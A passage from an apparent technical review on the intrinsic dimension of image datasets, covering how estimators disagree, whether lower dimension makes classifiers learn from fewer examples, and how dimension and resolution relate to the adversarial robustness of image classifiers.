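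A neighbourhood can also be too large. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2024) describes how the curvature of a surface can inflate the estimate at large scales, just as measurement errors do at small ones. Its method searches for a range of distances within which the density of points is constant. Computing the density requires the dimension, so the method adjusts the two together until they are consistent. *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning* (2007) reports the dimension as a function of scale instead of choosing one scale, much as Guth and colleagues later did with noise.

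There may be no suitable range of neighbourhood sizes. On a strongly curved surface with a lot of noise, any neighbourhood large enough to average out the noise may be too large to look flat. The 2025 survey calls this the noise–curvature dilemma and found that larger samples did not improve the estimates when noise was present. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, point out that noise also makes the question of intrinsic dimension partly ill-defined, because data with noise in every direction fill the whole ambient space.

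Most neighbour-distance estimators don't let the user set the scale directly. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains that fixing the number of neighbours sets it implicitly. A photograph's nearest neighbour is usually a different photograph, typically differing by tens of brightness steps at each pixel, so camera noise of one or two steps barely affects these estimates. Score-based estimators can work at much finer scales, where such noise matters.

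Shrinking a photograph also changes the scale, because it averages out fine detail. For m between 3 and 5, Pope and colleagues estimated 26 to 38 dimensions for ImageNet at full size but 15 to 22 at 32 × 32 pixels. Resolution is not the only difference, since the lower figures come from pairs of classes and therefore from far fewer images. For CIFAR-10, whose images are already 32 × 32 pixels, taking two classes at a time lowered the estimate only from 13–21 to 11–18. Using fewer classes therefore probably explains only part of ImageNet's drop, and lower resolution may explain the rest.

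### What scale and sample size can explain

For MNIST, the neighbour-distance estimates are about 14, while the score-based ones average about 119 across the digits in the larger of the two sets of measurements. A shortage of images can't explain the whole gap. By the same rough calculation as before, 60,000 points from a 119-dimensional Gaussian cloud equally wide in every direction would give a neighbour-distance estimate of about 60. The estimates of 14 and 119 can both be right only if digits vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. That seems plausible, since small changes in the grey pixels along the edge of a stroke would be weak variations, but no measurement has confirmed it.

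A difference in scale explains less of the disagreement for photographs. Guth and colleagues' results imply an average effective dimension of about 970 at a noise level of 45 brightness steps, roughly the size of the differences between neighbouring photographs, and still 160 at 255 steps. Both figures are upper bounds, but they are far above the 43 that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet. The two sets of results could still be compatible, because the noise experiment on CIFAR-10 shows that neighbour distances can underestimate a dimension by a factor of more than ten. Establishing that would require running both kinds of estimator on the same photographs at the same scale.

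Neither explanation accounts for the gap between GeoMLE's estimate of 96 for CIFAR-10 and the graph method's estimate of 7, since both methods start from neighbour distances in the same dataset. They also don't explain why two score-based methods give averages of 170 and 299 for pictures of clothing.

Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025) found a similar gap between methods in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, which used 72 × 72-pixel radio images of galaxies. The MLE gave values from about 8 to 40 for different groups of galaxies, and a score-based method gave much larger ones. A version of PCA that fits a single linear model to each group gave about 3,600 to 5,000 out of a possible 5,184. Font-Quer Roset and colleagues suggest that the classical estimates are too low and that noise in the images raises the score-based values. However, they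 found no strong relationship between an image's noise level and its estimated dimension, which weakens the noise explanation.

### Recent corrections

Ong and colleagues designed the L2N2 estimator partly to correct the underestimation from small samples. Like TwoNN, it uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each image to its two nearest neighbours. It averages −log log(r₂/r₁) over all images. With unlimited data, this average approaches log k + 0.577, where k is the intrinsic dimension. This holds for any distribution of the data on a smooth surface, as long as the density has upper and lower bounds. With limited data, the average is still close to a linear function of log k, but the slope and intercept are different. Ong and colleagues find the slope and intercept by simulating Gaussian datasets of known dimension and the same size.

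L2N2 recovered the dimension of spheres with 10 to 40 dimensions from 2,500 points, while TwoNN and the MLE underestimated it. On 24 artificial surfaces, L2N2's average error was 10%, compared with 11% for TwoNN and 16% for the MLE. It also gave higher estimates than TwoNN for MNIST and CIFAR-100. The MLE has a theoretical guarantee for unlimited data similar to L2N2's, so L2N2's advantage comes largely from the simulations. That advantage therefore depends on real images behaving like Gaussian data with the same number of points.

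For MNIST, Ong and colleagues checked their estimates by training autoencoders that compress each digit to between 13 and 31 values. Reconstruction error was lower when the number of values matched L2N2's estimate than when it matched TwoNN's, and adding more values brought no further improvement. In the experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues, however, the error kept falling until about 150 values. The networks and training differed, so the result of an autoencoder test seems to depend on more than the dimension of the data. L2N2 reduces a known bias, but most of the gap between its estimates and the score-based estimates remains.

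Huang and colleagues revised DANCo, which compares the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated balls of each candidate dimension. The simulated balls contain as many points as the dataset, so the comparison already allows for sample size. But the angles are unreliable when some images have much more contrast than others. Low-contrast images lie near the average image, which puts them relatively close to all the others. Many of a high-contrast image's nearest neighbours are therefore in roughly the same direction from it, so the angles between them are smaller than in the simulations.

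To test this, Huang and colleagues generated 70-dimensional Gaussian data and multiplied each point by a random factor to imitate differences in contrast. The original DANCo estimated the dimension as 22.8, and a version that ignores the average angle but keeps the spread of the angles estimated it as 66.7. Using only the distances gave 71.2, so dropping the angles would have been the simplest repair on these data. The table shows how the revision changes the estimates for six classes of real images.

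| Class | Original DANCo | Average angle ignored | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 3 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 14.9 |
| MNIST, digit 7 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, birds | 18.8 | 34.0 | 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10, cats | 21.2 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet, koalas | 24.9 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet, butterflies | 28.1 | 58.8 | 36.1 |

The revision hardly affects the digits but raises the estimates for photographs by more than half. Huang and colleagues also equalised the contrast of the koala pictures by subtracting each picture's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This raised the original estimate from 24.9 to 72.2 and the revised one from 45.0 to 70.0. Equalising contrast can't increase the true dimension, because the new picture is a smooth function of the old one. Either the estimates for the unaltered pictures were much too low, perhaps because the pictures differ in contrast, or those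 for the equalised pictures are too high, perhaps because equalisation amplifies the pixel noise in low-contrast pictures.

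## Does lower intrinsic dimension make learning easier?

Different estimators give different intrinsic dimensions for the same dataset, but most rank MNIST below CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This ranking is enough to test whether networks need fewer examples to classify lower-dimensional images, at least when there are no adversarial attacks.

Lower intrinsic dimension might make learning easier because fewer examples are needed to cover the data. Suppose the images fill a k-dimensional cube of side L, and a learner needs one example in every cell of side r. The cube contains (L/r)^k cells, so if L is twice r, the learner needs 65,536 examples in 16 dimensions and about 4.3 billion in 32. The number of examples also depends on L, which measures how widely the images vary. If an experiment raises k and L together, we can't tell which of them made learning harder.

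### Images with a controlled number of dimensions

Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, the image generator from their tests of the MLE, to make pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. They generated four datasets, with 16, 32, 64 and 128 free numbers. Every picture had 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the ambient dimension was always 3,072. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, to tell the breeds apart, using larger and larger training sets. Each time, they trained the network until it fitted all its training pictures, then measured its error on 1,700 test pictures. The more free numbers a dataset had, the more training pictures the network needed to reach the same error.

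Pope and colleagues also kept all 128 numbers free and resized the pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels a side. This varied the ambient dimension from 768 to 196,608 but had little or no effect on how many examples the network needed. They call this the first experimental demonstration that intrinsic dimension matters to deep networks' performance on new images and ambient dimension does not. However, they enlarged the pictures by copying pixels, which added no information, so the experiment shows only that redundant pixels are harmless. A camera with more pixels also records finer detail, which could raise the intrinsic dimension.

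The experiment with free numbers has a different weakness, because it changes the spread of the data along with its dimension. If every free number has the same spread, the typical distance between two random lists grows with the square root of how many numbers are free. Lists with 128 free numbers are about 2.8 times as far apart as lists with 16, and the pictures become visibly more diverse. Both k and L increase, and the two breeds may overlap more. The MLE also gave almost the same dimension for 64 and 128 free numbers, so measured dimension can't explain any difference in difficulty between those two datasets. A cleaner experiment would narrow the range of each number as more of them became free, to keep the overall spread the same.

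Pope and colleagues ran a similar test on FONTS, a dataset of characters in various typefaces. They applied zero to four kinds of random transformation, chosen from scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing. The table shows the MLE's estimates of k for two choices of m, the number of neighbours.

| Kinds of transformation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
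| m = 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

Datasets with higher estimates again generally required more examples. This is better evidence than the dog pictures, because a slightly tilted or enlarged letter is still clearly the same letter, so the transformations should add little overlap between classes. But each transformation also makes the images more varied, so L still rises with k. The estimates also don't reflect the number of transformations accurately. With m = 5, the first transformation adds 2.7 dimensions and the fourth only 0.6, although each should add at least one.

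### Existing datasets and added noise

To test real images, Pope and colleagues drew five random pairs of classes from each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and resized everything to 32 × 32 colour pixels. With three neighbours, the estimated dimension averaged 7.5 for MNIST, 8.5 for SVHN, 11.4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.4 for ImageNet. ResNet-18 broadly needed more examples for the datasets with higher estimates. However, some of the error curves crossed when the training sets were small, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer in difficulty than expected from their dimensions. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension matters for real images but is not the only property that does. They suggest that the separation between classes and the number of classes may also matter.

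Even that conclusion is somewhat stronger than this experiment supports. Four datasets can be ranked in only 24 ways, and almost any measure of visual complexity would rank digits as the simplest and ImageNet photographs as the most complex. The datasets also differ in background, framing and the variety of objects within a class, any of which could affect both the estimated dimension and how hard the dataset is to learn.

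The best accuracies on the full datasets fit the ranking less well. Pope and colleagues list 99.37% for CIFAR-10 and 99.01% for SVHN, although SVHN has the lower estimated dimension. CIFAR-100's estimate is also slightly below CIFAR-10's, but its best accuracy was 93.51%. The obvious reason is that CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. The estimators don't use labels, so they can't measure this kind of difficulty.

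Pope and colleagues also trained the network on their noisy versions of CIFAR-10, whose noise had 256 to 2,560 independent components. The network mostly needed more examples for the versions with higher dimension. But the noise also hid the objects, so a network would need more examples whether or not dimension matters in itself. The noise values were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a standard deviation of 0.29, or about 74 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Pope and colleagues describe the procedure both as adding noise along random directions and as replacing random pixels. If they replaced 2,560 of the 3,072 values, only a sixth of each picture was left.

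### Scaling laws

If dimension controls difficulty, it should affect how quickly the error falls as networks or training sets grow. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a specific rate. Suppose a network with P adjustable parameters divides a k-dimensional cube of side 1 into about P cells and fits a linear function in each. The cells have side s = P^(−1/k). A linear function misses a smooth target by about s² within a cell, so the squared error is about s⁴, which gives

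error ∝ P^(−4/k).

Halving the error then takes 2^(k/4) times as many parameters. This is a factor of 2 for k = 4, 32 for k = 20 and 1,024 for k = 40.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the argument to the number of training examples n. The distance from a new image to the nearest training image shrinks as n^(−1/k). They prove that the error shrinks at least this fast, up to a constant, if the network fits all its training data exactly and neither its output nor the correct answer changes too abruptly between nearby images. For smooth functions they expect the faster rate of n^(−4/k). The formula of Spigler and colleagues gives the same rate for a target with two derivatives, which is roughly the smoothness needed to match their learning curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

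Artificial data give the clearest support. Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate a "teacher", a network with random weights and between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated k by applying TwoNN to the activity of each student's last hidden layer, and the error fell with student size at almost exactly the predicted rate, with an exponent of 4/k. The error fell somewhat faster than the true number of inputs would imply, because the exponent was about 5.5 divided by that number instead of 4 divided by it. The 5.5 dropped to 4.6 when they chose the most nonlinear of 5,000 random teachers. Bahri and colleagues found the same agreement with 4/k when they varied the number of training examples. Sharma and Kaplan gave every input the same range however many inputs there were, so the side L of the cube stayed fixed while k changed, a control that the pictures of dogs and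 letters lack.

A high-dimensional dataset can still be easy to learn if the correct answer splits into simple parts. Sharma and Kaplan also built a target by adding two functions, each with three inputs of its own. The data had about six dimensions, but the error fell at the rate expected for three dimensions, presumably because the network could learn the two functions separately.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement with the theory for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but less clear trends on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Even on CIFAR-10, the networks did better on their training images than on new ones, whereas the theory assumes unlimited data. Bahri and colleagues also call the relation "less clear" for standard image datasets.

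Sharma and Kaplan measured k in the last hidden layer rather than in the pixels. By that layer, a good classifier has discarded much of what doesn't affect the label. A low dimension there may therefore be a result of successful learning rather than its cause, and it is weak evidence about whether the original images are low-dimensional.

Two further experiments by Bahri and colleagues help separate the effects of the images and the labels. When they merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader groups, the error changed but the rate at which it fell with more data did not. When they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the rate depended strongly on the noise level. The strict number of dimensions can't easily explain this, because even very weak Gaussian noise gives the data all 3,072 dimensions. The effect must come either from the number of dimensions visible at a coarser scale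 or from the loss of information about the objects.

### Equal dimension, unequal difficulty

The labels still affect the size of the error, even if they don't affect the rate. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared four standard datasets (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) with seven sets of medical scans, including chest X-rays and brain scans. They trained six networks on two-class problems with 500 to 1,750 images each. Within each group of datasets, the test error generally rose with the estimated dimension, which agrees with the results of Pope and colleagues for a wider range of networks. But at the same dimension and training-set size, the networks usually did much worse on medical images.

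Konz and Mazurowski attribute the difference to *label sharpness*, which measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels. For images x_i with labels y_i of 0 or 1, it is

K = max |y_i − y_j| / ‖x_i − x_j‖,

where the maximum runs over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 images. Only pairs with different labels count, so K is 1 divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. If the closest such pair is 20 units apart, K is 0.05. A small tumour can change the label of a scan while leaving nearly all of it the same, so medical datasets should have high values. The measured values were typically about 2.5 × 10^−4 for medical images and 1 × 10^−4 for the others.

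These values fit a pixel range of 0 to 255, not the stated range of 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, two images with 150,528 pixel values each are at most 388 apart, so K can't be below 0.0026. On a scale from 0 to 255, the closest pairs with different labels would be about 4,000 apart for medical images and 10,000 apart for the others. Changing the scale multiplies every K by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

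To relate sharpness to error, Konz and Mazurowski start from the bound of Bahri and colleagues, which contains a constant for how abruptly the labels or the network's output can change. They argue that with enough data this constant approaches K, and obtain

log(test loss) ≈ −(1/k) log n + log K + a,

where a is the same for all datasets. The number of examples and the dimension determine how fast the loss falls, while sharpness multiplies it by a fixed factor. This is consistent with the finding that merging classes leaves the rate unchanged. For the same n and k, the typical medical dataset should have 2.5 times the loss of the typical non-medical one.

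Including K made the formula fit the observed losses better, but any quantity that is higher for medical images would probably have done so. Sharpness also depends on how similar the images are, not just on their labels. Scans of one body part from similar angles resemble each other whatever their diagnosis, and this alone brings the closest pairs together. Because K depends on a single pair, one wrong label on a near-duplicate could also raise it greatly. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that they can't show sharpness causes the difference.

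The formula also poorly predicts the effect of more data. CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays both have about 15 to 17 dimensions. According to the formula, going from 1,000 to 9,250 training images should reduce the loss on both to about 87% of its original value. The loss actually fell to between 11% and 31% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and to between 57% and 90% on the X-rays. If the formula is only an upper limit, it allows the faster fall on CIFAR-10. But the ratio of the X-ray loss to the CIFAR-10 loss should have stayed the same, and it grew for every network. One possible reason is that some X-ray labels are uncertain or wrong, which would cause errors that more images can't remove.

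Konz and Mazurowski tested sharpness more directly by comparing two tasks on the same collection of brain scans. Networks learned to detect either any of five kinds of bleeding (sharpness 2.1 × 10^−4) or only one kind (1.45 × 10^−4). All six networks were more accurate on the less sharp task, at 80% to 85% compared with 73% to 76%, but only four had a lower test loss, which is what the formula predicts. The result supports the idea that labels matter independently of dimension, but it is one comparison between two tasks.

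### A one-dimensional dataset that is hard to learn

Kiani and colleagues prove that learning can be infeasible even when the data lie on a smooth curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The difficulty comes from the curve's length. By the earlier count of cells, a curve of length L needs L/r examples, and L can grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

A limit on curvature doesn't prevent this. Kiani and colleagues measure curvature by the *reach*, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 3 has a reach of 3, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. If two strands of a curve run one unit apart, the reach is at most 0.5. A large reach therefore rules out both sharp bends and parts of the surface that almost touch.

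The images in the theorem have d pixel values between 0 and 1, so they lie in a cube with 2^d corners. For any a below 1/2, Kiani and colleagues construct curves whose reach may grow as d^a but that still pass about 2^(d^(1−2a)) corners. Ignoring constants, that is about 270 million corners for 784 pixels and a = 1/4. Each curve passes the corners in the order of a Gray code, a sequence such as 00, 01, 11, 10 in which only one digit changes at a time.

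A small network with one hidden layer defines the correct answers along this curve. It approximates a *parity function*, which depends on whether a secret set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing a 0 to a 1 at any of those positions flips the answer, so the answer at one corner is little help in predicting the answers at neighbouring corners.

The theorem covers *statistical query* algorithms, which learn only by querying averages over the data and receive each answer to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, works approximately like this because each step follows an average over many examples. Any statistical query algorithm needs at least on the order of τ²·2^(d^c) queries, for some c above 0, to learn these functions accurately. For a fixed tolerance, this number grows faster than any power of d.

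This obstacle is computational. About d labelled examples contain enough information to identify a parity function, but finding it from averages takes too many steps. Kiani and colleagues also prove a version of this result that applies to every efficient algorithm, if certain cryptographic functions are as hard to predict as researchers believe. So networks can fail to learn from low-dimensional data even when a few examples contain enough information.

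The same work gives a condition under which learning is feasible. The dimension k must stay fixed as d grows, and a number of random examples polynomial in d and 1/ε must be enough to put an example within ε of nearly every new image. A learner can then copy the answer from the nearest example, as long as the correct answers come from a network of fixed depth whose width and weights are not too large. Surfaces that curve like a sphere everywhere satisfy this condition. So do surfaces whose reach grows faster than √d, because their volume can grow only polynomially. The cube's longest diagonal has length √d, so such a surface must be nearly flat across the whole cube.

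Kiani and colleagues tested both cases by training networks. Networks trained on 1,000 examples from a 10-dimensional sphere reached a low test error at every ambient dimension they tried. With data from a winding curve of reach 0.5, the networks succeeded only when the ambient dimension was small, even though they received new examples at every training step and were larger than the network that produced the answers.

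Real images probably fall between these cases. Mainly because the estimated dimension varies so much between image classes, Kiani and colleagues place real images in an intermediate category for which they have no theorem. Both results also concern what happens as d grows without limit, so no single dataset can satisfy or violate them. Labels such as "truck" are presumably nothing like parity functions, since networks do learn them. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the experiments of Pope and colleagues, but it does show that a low k alone can't explain why learning works.

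Even in 14 dimensions, covering the space with examples doesn't explain why learning works. Dividing a 14-dimensional cube of side 1 into cells of side 0.1 and putting one example in each cell would take 10^14 examples, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

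## Does lower intrinsic dimension make classifiers more robust?

Covering a surface with examples is not enough for robustness, because an attacker can leave the surface. People who discuss low dimension and robustness often have one of two claims in mind. One is that low-dimensional data make it possible to learn a robust classifier from relatively few examples. The other is that ordinary training on such data tends to produce a fragile classifier, since the examples give little or no information about directions that lead off the surface. Both can be true of the same dataset, because a robust classifier may be available even when ordinary training finds a fragile one.

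### A tilted boundary

Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A linear classifier computes ax + by and uses the sign as the label. Since y is zero for every example, b doesn't affect the labels. With b = 0, the boundary between the classes is vertical and lies 1 unit from each class. With a = 1 and b = 10, the boundary is almost horizontal. It still classifies every example correctly, but it is only 1/√(1 + 10²), or about 0.1, from each class. An attacker can therefore change the label by moving a point 0.1 units almost straight up or down.

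Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the matching input value. The input value for b is always zero here, so b keeps its random starting value, and training on more examples from the line doesn't change it.

Each extra direction off the line adds another such weight, and MNIST may have 770 of these directions. Suppose a is 1 and each of the 770 off-line weights is +0.1 or −0.1. One off-line weight alone would reduce the distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.995, but all 770 together reduce it to 0.34. If the attacker may change every coordinate by ε, an ε of 1/(1 + 77), or about 0.013, is enough to reach the boundary.

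The same data also support the optimistic claim. Adversarial training shrinks the weights on directions off the line to zero, because these weights make attacks easier and never help to fit the examples. A penalty on large weights has the same effect. One example from each class is then enough to learn the most robust boundary, however many directions lead off the line.

### The tube around the data

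Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, extend this picture to curved surfaces. They consider the tube of all points within distance ε of the data. A classifier is robust at radius ε if it is correct everywhere in the tube. The surface has only k dimensions, but the tube has all d, so examples that cover the surface well can leave most of the tube uncovered. In high codimension, the share of the tube's volume within ε of one of n training examples is at most about

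n · (ε^k / V) · (2π/(d − k))^(k/2),

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface. With n fixed, this share goes to zero as the codimension d − k grows.

One test dataset consists of two parallel squares, one for each class, with sides of 20 units and a gap of 2 units. With a grid of 450 training points, every point on the squares is within 1 unit of a training point. For ε = 1, the exact version of the bound is about 3.5/d, so the training points cover at most 35% of the tube in 10 dimensions and 3.5% in 100.

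Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks adversarially on these squares with ε = 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and smaller attacks were enough as the codimension grew. Training on denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but they remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using the original 450 points. That classifier copies the label of the closest training example, and it made no errors.

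Its success follows from a calculation. Suppose an attacker moves a point a distance ε off its square, toward the other one, and the nearest example of its own class is δ away along the square. The distance to that example is √(ε² + δ²), while every example of the other class is at least 2 − ε away. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label as long as δ is below 2√(1 − ε). A learner that is reliable only within distance 1 of each example needs δ to be at most √(1 − ε²), which is smaller by a factor of at least √2. The number of examples needed to cover a k-dimensional surface grows as 1/δ^k, so this learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or 128 times as many for k = 14. Neither requirement depends on d, which supports the optimistic claim.

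The second learner is meant to model adversarial training, but the model is pessimistic because the learner may behave arbitrarily away from the examples. Real networks extrapolate, and a network that placed a flat boundary midway between the squares would be correct throughout the tube. The networks in the experiment failed to do this, but that doesn't show that adversarial training must fail.

The advantage of nearest neighbours may not carry over to images either. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell changed MNIST images by up to 0.5 per pixel to fool an adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on the same images. But an attack they designed against the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled that classifier and not the network.

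They also tested whether attacks point off the surface, using two concentric circles as data. The table compares the share of attacks within 10 degrees of the off-surface directions with the share expected from random directions.

| Codimension | Attacks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

The attacks clearly favour directions off the surface when the codimension is low, but the measurement is uninformative when the codimension is high, because almost every direction then leads off the surface.

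### Faint clues off the surface

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, derive a bound on the size of attack that a network can withstand. Their data form m parallel k-dimensional clusters, each shifted by its own random offset with standard deviation τ at every pixel. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer, trained on unaltered examples until it converges.

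After such training, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. The examples include the offsets, so the weights also have a component that points off the surface. This component does no harm on unaltered data, because every example in a cluster has the same offset, which makes the offset a faint clue to the label. But an attacker can change the predicted label by altering only the offset.

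This mechanism differs from the tilted boundary, where the off-surface weights were left over from the start of training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) analysed such leftover weights for data in a flat subspace. Haldar and colleagues object that these weights become negligible if training runs long enough, because the useful weights keep growing. In their simulations, starting with smaller weights or penalising large weights made the networks only slightly more robust, which suggests that leftover weights were not the main problem there.

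Let g be the codimension. If the two labels have similar numbers of clusters, an off-surface attack with an ℓ2 norm of order k/(τ√(mg)) is enough to change the label. For per-pixel changes, the order is k√(log g)/(τg). The theorem's conditions limit τ to about √(k/d). At that limit, the ℓ2 bound levels off near √(k/m) as d grows, while the per-pixel bound shrinks to zero like √(k log d / d).

The ℓ2 result supports the pessimistic claim less strongly than the per-pixel result suggests. Haldar and colleagues also construct an attack along the surface whose ℓ2 norm is of the same order, √(k/m). The per-pixel bound shrinks mainly because an attack of fixed total length is spread over more pixels. In their simulations, the per-pixel size of attacks along the surface also went to zero. The constants in the proof are very large, and its conditions can all hold only if k is above about two million.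 The theorem therefore shows a tendency in a simplified model and does not apply directly to images.

### How low dimension can protect a classifier

Javanmard and Mehrabi reach a more optimistic conclusion with a latent model, in which a matrix W turns k hidden Gaussian numbers z into d pixel values. In its simplest version, z has mean μ for one class and −μ for the other. The most accurate classifier on unaltered images recovers z from the image and computes the score z·μ. Only the part of an attack that lies along the surface containing the unaltered images can affect this classifier.

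Let σ be the smallest nonzero singular value of W. An attack with ℓ2 norm ε changes the recovered z by at most ε/σ, and so changes the score by at most ε‖μ‖/σ. Within each class the score has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖, so the attack moves it by at most ε/σ standard deviations. An interval w standard deviations wide contains at most 0.4w of a Gaussian's probability, so the attack can turn at most a fraction 0.4ε/σ of the predictions from correct to incorrect.

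In the example with equal singular values, σ is √(d/k). With d = 784 pixels and k = 14, an ℓ2 attack of norm 1 spoils at most 5% of the predictions. Changes of 0.1 per pixel spoil at most 15%, or at most 40% if k = 100. Each pixel is another measurement of the same k hidden numbers, so when k is small, an attacker has to change many pixels consistently.

Not every classifier benefits from a lower k/d. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that a classifier that uses only the first pixel stays fragile however small k/d is. That classifier is also little better than guessing when k is large, so a tilted boundary is a better example of an accurate but fragile classifier. Another of their theorems quantifies the effect of tilt for linear classifiers. If a share s of the weight vector's squared length lies off the surface, the condition for robustness becomes stricter by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). In the plane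 with a = 1 and b = 10, s is 0.99 and the factor is about 10.

Adversarial training removes the tilt in this model without using W. Off-surface weights lengthen the weight vector, which raises the worst-case loss without improving the fit. The proof covers linear classifiers on data that lie in a flat subspace. In simulations with 100 pixels and 300 examples, the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy also closed as k fell for three curved versions of the data.

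Haldar and colleagues found the opposite in their simulations, where networks became more robust as k grew with d fixed at 2,000. The two models scale the signal differently. Haldar and colleagues place the cluster centres at a distance of about √k from the origin, so a larger k moves the clusters apart. In Javanmard and Mehrabi's simulations, the distance between the classes is proportional to √(d/k), so a larger k brings them together. In both cases, k may affect robustness largely by changing the distance between classes, and we can't determine from either model which scaling is right for photographs.

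Javanmard and Mehrabi also tested their theory on digits. They fitted mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussians to MNIST's zeros and sixes, generated new digits from the fitted models, and attacked the optimal classifier for those models. For one example digit at each dimension, changing the label took a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 22.6 with 1 dimension, 11 with 10 and 7 with 100. At a norm of 12, the share of predictions that the attacks spoiled fell toward zero as the dimension decreased.

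These numbers overstate the classifier's robustness. Two randomly chosen MNIST digits are only about 10 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so an attacker allowed a perturbation of norm 12 could often replace a zero with a six. Javanmard and Mehrabi's attacks missed such changes because they computed the attacks on a separate neural network and then applied them to the optimal classifier. The experiment shows that these transferred attacks work less well on lower-dimensional digits, but a direct attack might not show the same trend.

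### More pixels in the same picture

Researchers can't easily change the intrinsic dimension of real images, but they can increase the codimension by adding pixels. Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 and leaves the distance between any two digits unchanged. Convolutional networks trained on digits with wider borders were easier to fool with attacks measured in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. The size of the ℓ2 attack needed to fool them fell at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. Wider borders also made networks for Fashion-MNIST easier to fool with per-pixel attacks.

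A classifier that ignored the border would be just as robust as one trained on the original digits, so the border did not make the task harder. The loss of robustness must come from what the networks learned. This is good evidence for the pessimistic claim, though a constant grey border is a very artificial way to add pixels.

Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs. They resized the photographs to 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, so the ambient dimension ranged from 12,288 to 307,200. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension rose only slightly, from 20.9 to 22.8 with MLE and from 28.9 to 31.3 with TwoNN. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on unaltered images, but those trained at higher resolution were less accurate under the same per-pixel attack.

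Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a much larger test of resolution, with 192 trained networks. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 artificial images, where the task is to identify which of 10 image generators made each one.

They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each size, they trained four kinds of network without a defence and with three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and noise removal from the input by another network. Their attack looked for the smallest change that altered each prediction. They recorded the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

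The table shows some of the VegSeed results. Each value is the square root of the recorded change, in steps on the 255-step brightness scale. CLIP is a large pretrained image encoder, used here with a small classifier on top.

| Network and defence | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EfficientNet, JPEG compression | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
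| ResNet-50, noise removal | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| EfficientNet, adversarial training | 6.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Attacks became easier as resolution increased, with or without a defence, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the same trend for the other two datasets. Forcing the network to choose a particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than causing any wrong label, and the difference shrank at higher resolution. Some of the smallest attacks might not work in practice, because saving an image rounds every value to a whole brightness step.

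The trend depends on measuring the change per pixel. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the total ℓ2 norm of the change rose from 1.7 to 4.5 as image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels per side, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. But enlarging two pictures this much also multiplies the ℓ2 distance between them by about 6, so the change per pixel is the fairer comparison.

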